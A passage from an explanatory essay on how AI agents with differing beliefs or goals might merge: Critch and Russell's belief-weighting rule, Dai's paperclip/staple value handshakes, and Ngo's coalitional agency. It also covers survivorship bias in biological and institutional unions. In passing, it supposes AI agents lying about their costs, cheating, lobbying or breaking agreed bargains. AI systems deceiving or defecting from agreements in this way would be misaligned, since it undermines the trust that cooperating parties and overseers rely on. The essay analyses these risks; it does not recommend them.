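A merged agent could also keep both founders' beliefs. Under Critch and Russell's rule, it would judge each founder's prospects by that founder's own beliefs, so it could make both guesses. But Critch and Russell assume that the founders know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Two AIs with different answers about the safe should probably both become less confident when they learn that an equally confident agent disagrees. If their confidence fell to 60 percent, a guess would be worth only 1.8, and neither AI would guess, even alone.

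Economists have known since 1979 that when people's beliefs differ, an agent with one consistent set of beliefs and values may be unable to follow every preference they all share, unless it ignores everyone but one person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) extends this result to people who are unsure which probabilities are right. The combined agent must still ignore someone unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible. Even a slight difference in beliefs can cause this problem. To merge, agents with different beliefs therefore have to give up either the single set of beliefs or the requirement to follow every preference they all share.

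### Coalitions instead of one utility function

Different goals can also make a simple merger unacceptable. In another of Dai's examples, one AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 percent turned into staples, and neither values a smaller share. A merged agent that added their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to join. A coin toss between the goals would be fairer, but an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The AIs could toss the coin before building their successor, but the loser would have a reason to back out.

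The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks cases like the following reveal a general weakness in merging utility functions. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. A merged agent will give all the cake to whichever of them it weights more heavily. If it weights them equally, it won't care who gets the cake, so a tiny bribe could decide the outcome. Alice and Bob might want the agent to value fairness, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent that preference.

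Ngo proposes *coalitional agency*, in which the members of a merged agent keep their own goals and make decisions by an agreed procedure. They might vote, for example, or each take charge of one kind of decision. The best procedures would be those that members do best by following honestly. Ngo's example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If Alice cuts the cake into pieces that she values equally, she is sure of half by her own estimate, whatever Bob says about his tastes. (If she knows his tastes, she may do better by cutting it unequally, so even this procedure doesn't fully reward honesty.)

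In a more elaborate version, members would bet on their predictions in a market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. This would let them handle situations they hadn't foreseen when they merged. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative, and acknowledges that such procedures are hard to design and their behaviour hard to predict.

One critic replied that Alice and Bob should be happy with the merged agent that weights them equally. It could give all the cake to whichever of them was cheaper to supply, and if each were equally likely to be the cheaper one, each would expect more cake than from an equal split. Ngo answered that both would then have a reason to lie about their costs, and that whoever turned out to be more expensive would want to break the deal. An outsider could also offer the agent cheaper pies only if Alice ate them, which would divert Bob's resources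 to her.

Another critic argued, much as Harsanyi's theorem suggests, that rational agents would choose a Pareto-optimal merger and so maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. This is a good argument if the agents share the same beliefs, can foresee their options and can trust each other's reports, but Ngo's proposal is mainly for agents that don't meet these conditions.

A coalition could correct a bad bargain, but it would bring back some of the problems Dai's merger was supposed to remove, because its members would still have separate goals and could lobby, cheat or leave. A single utility function prevents these problems, but the founders must fix its terms in advance. The better choice probably depends on whether the founders have more to fear from each other or from circumstances they failed to predict.

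### Unions that left no trace

The older unions may be a misleading guide to any of these choices because of survivorship bias, since the ones that lasted are much easier to study. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of microbes once formed partnerships, and that in 900 of them the host passed its partner to its offspring (vertical transmission). If 9 of those 900 lasted, and so did 1 of the other 100, then 90 percent of the surviving partnerships would have had vertical transmission. It would seem to explain their survival, even though partnerships without it survived at the same rate of 1 percent.

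The bias is probably worst for ancient biological unions, since a failed partnership between two microbes seldom leaves a fossil. Laboratory work helps because researchers can watch partnerships fail. In one experiment, a new partnership between a fungus and implanted bacteria soon disappeared when researchers stopped selecting the spores that carried the bacteria. Failed states and mergers usually leave records, although historians have written much more about some than others. A union that is still forming presents a different problem. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) observes that people can hardly check guesses about a higher-level organism that may not exist yet.

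Success also means different things in different unions. Biologists usually judge an organism by its descendants, and investors judge a firm by its profits. A state can last for centuries while treating many of its people badly. A merged AI that never copied itself would fail by the biologist's standard, as a sterile mule does, but it might do everything its founders wanted. Shi (2026) makes a related distinction in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. A combination of people and AI could evolve as one individual without being organized as one mind.

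Duration is an especially poor measure of a value handshake's success. As with mitochondria, a union's survival doesn't show that both founders gained by joining. An AI agent that joins a merger wants its goals achieved and need not care how long the merged agent survives. Suppose a merged agent made 300 tons each of paperclips and thumbtacks, as agreed, and then broke up. The thumbtack agent would have got what it wanted. It would have been better off keeping its brass and making thumbtacks alone if the merged agent had lasted forever but gradually stopped making them.
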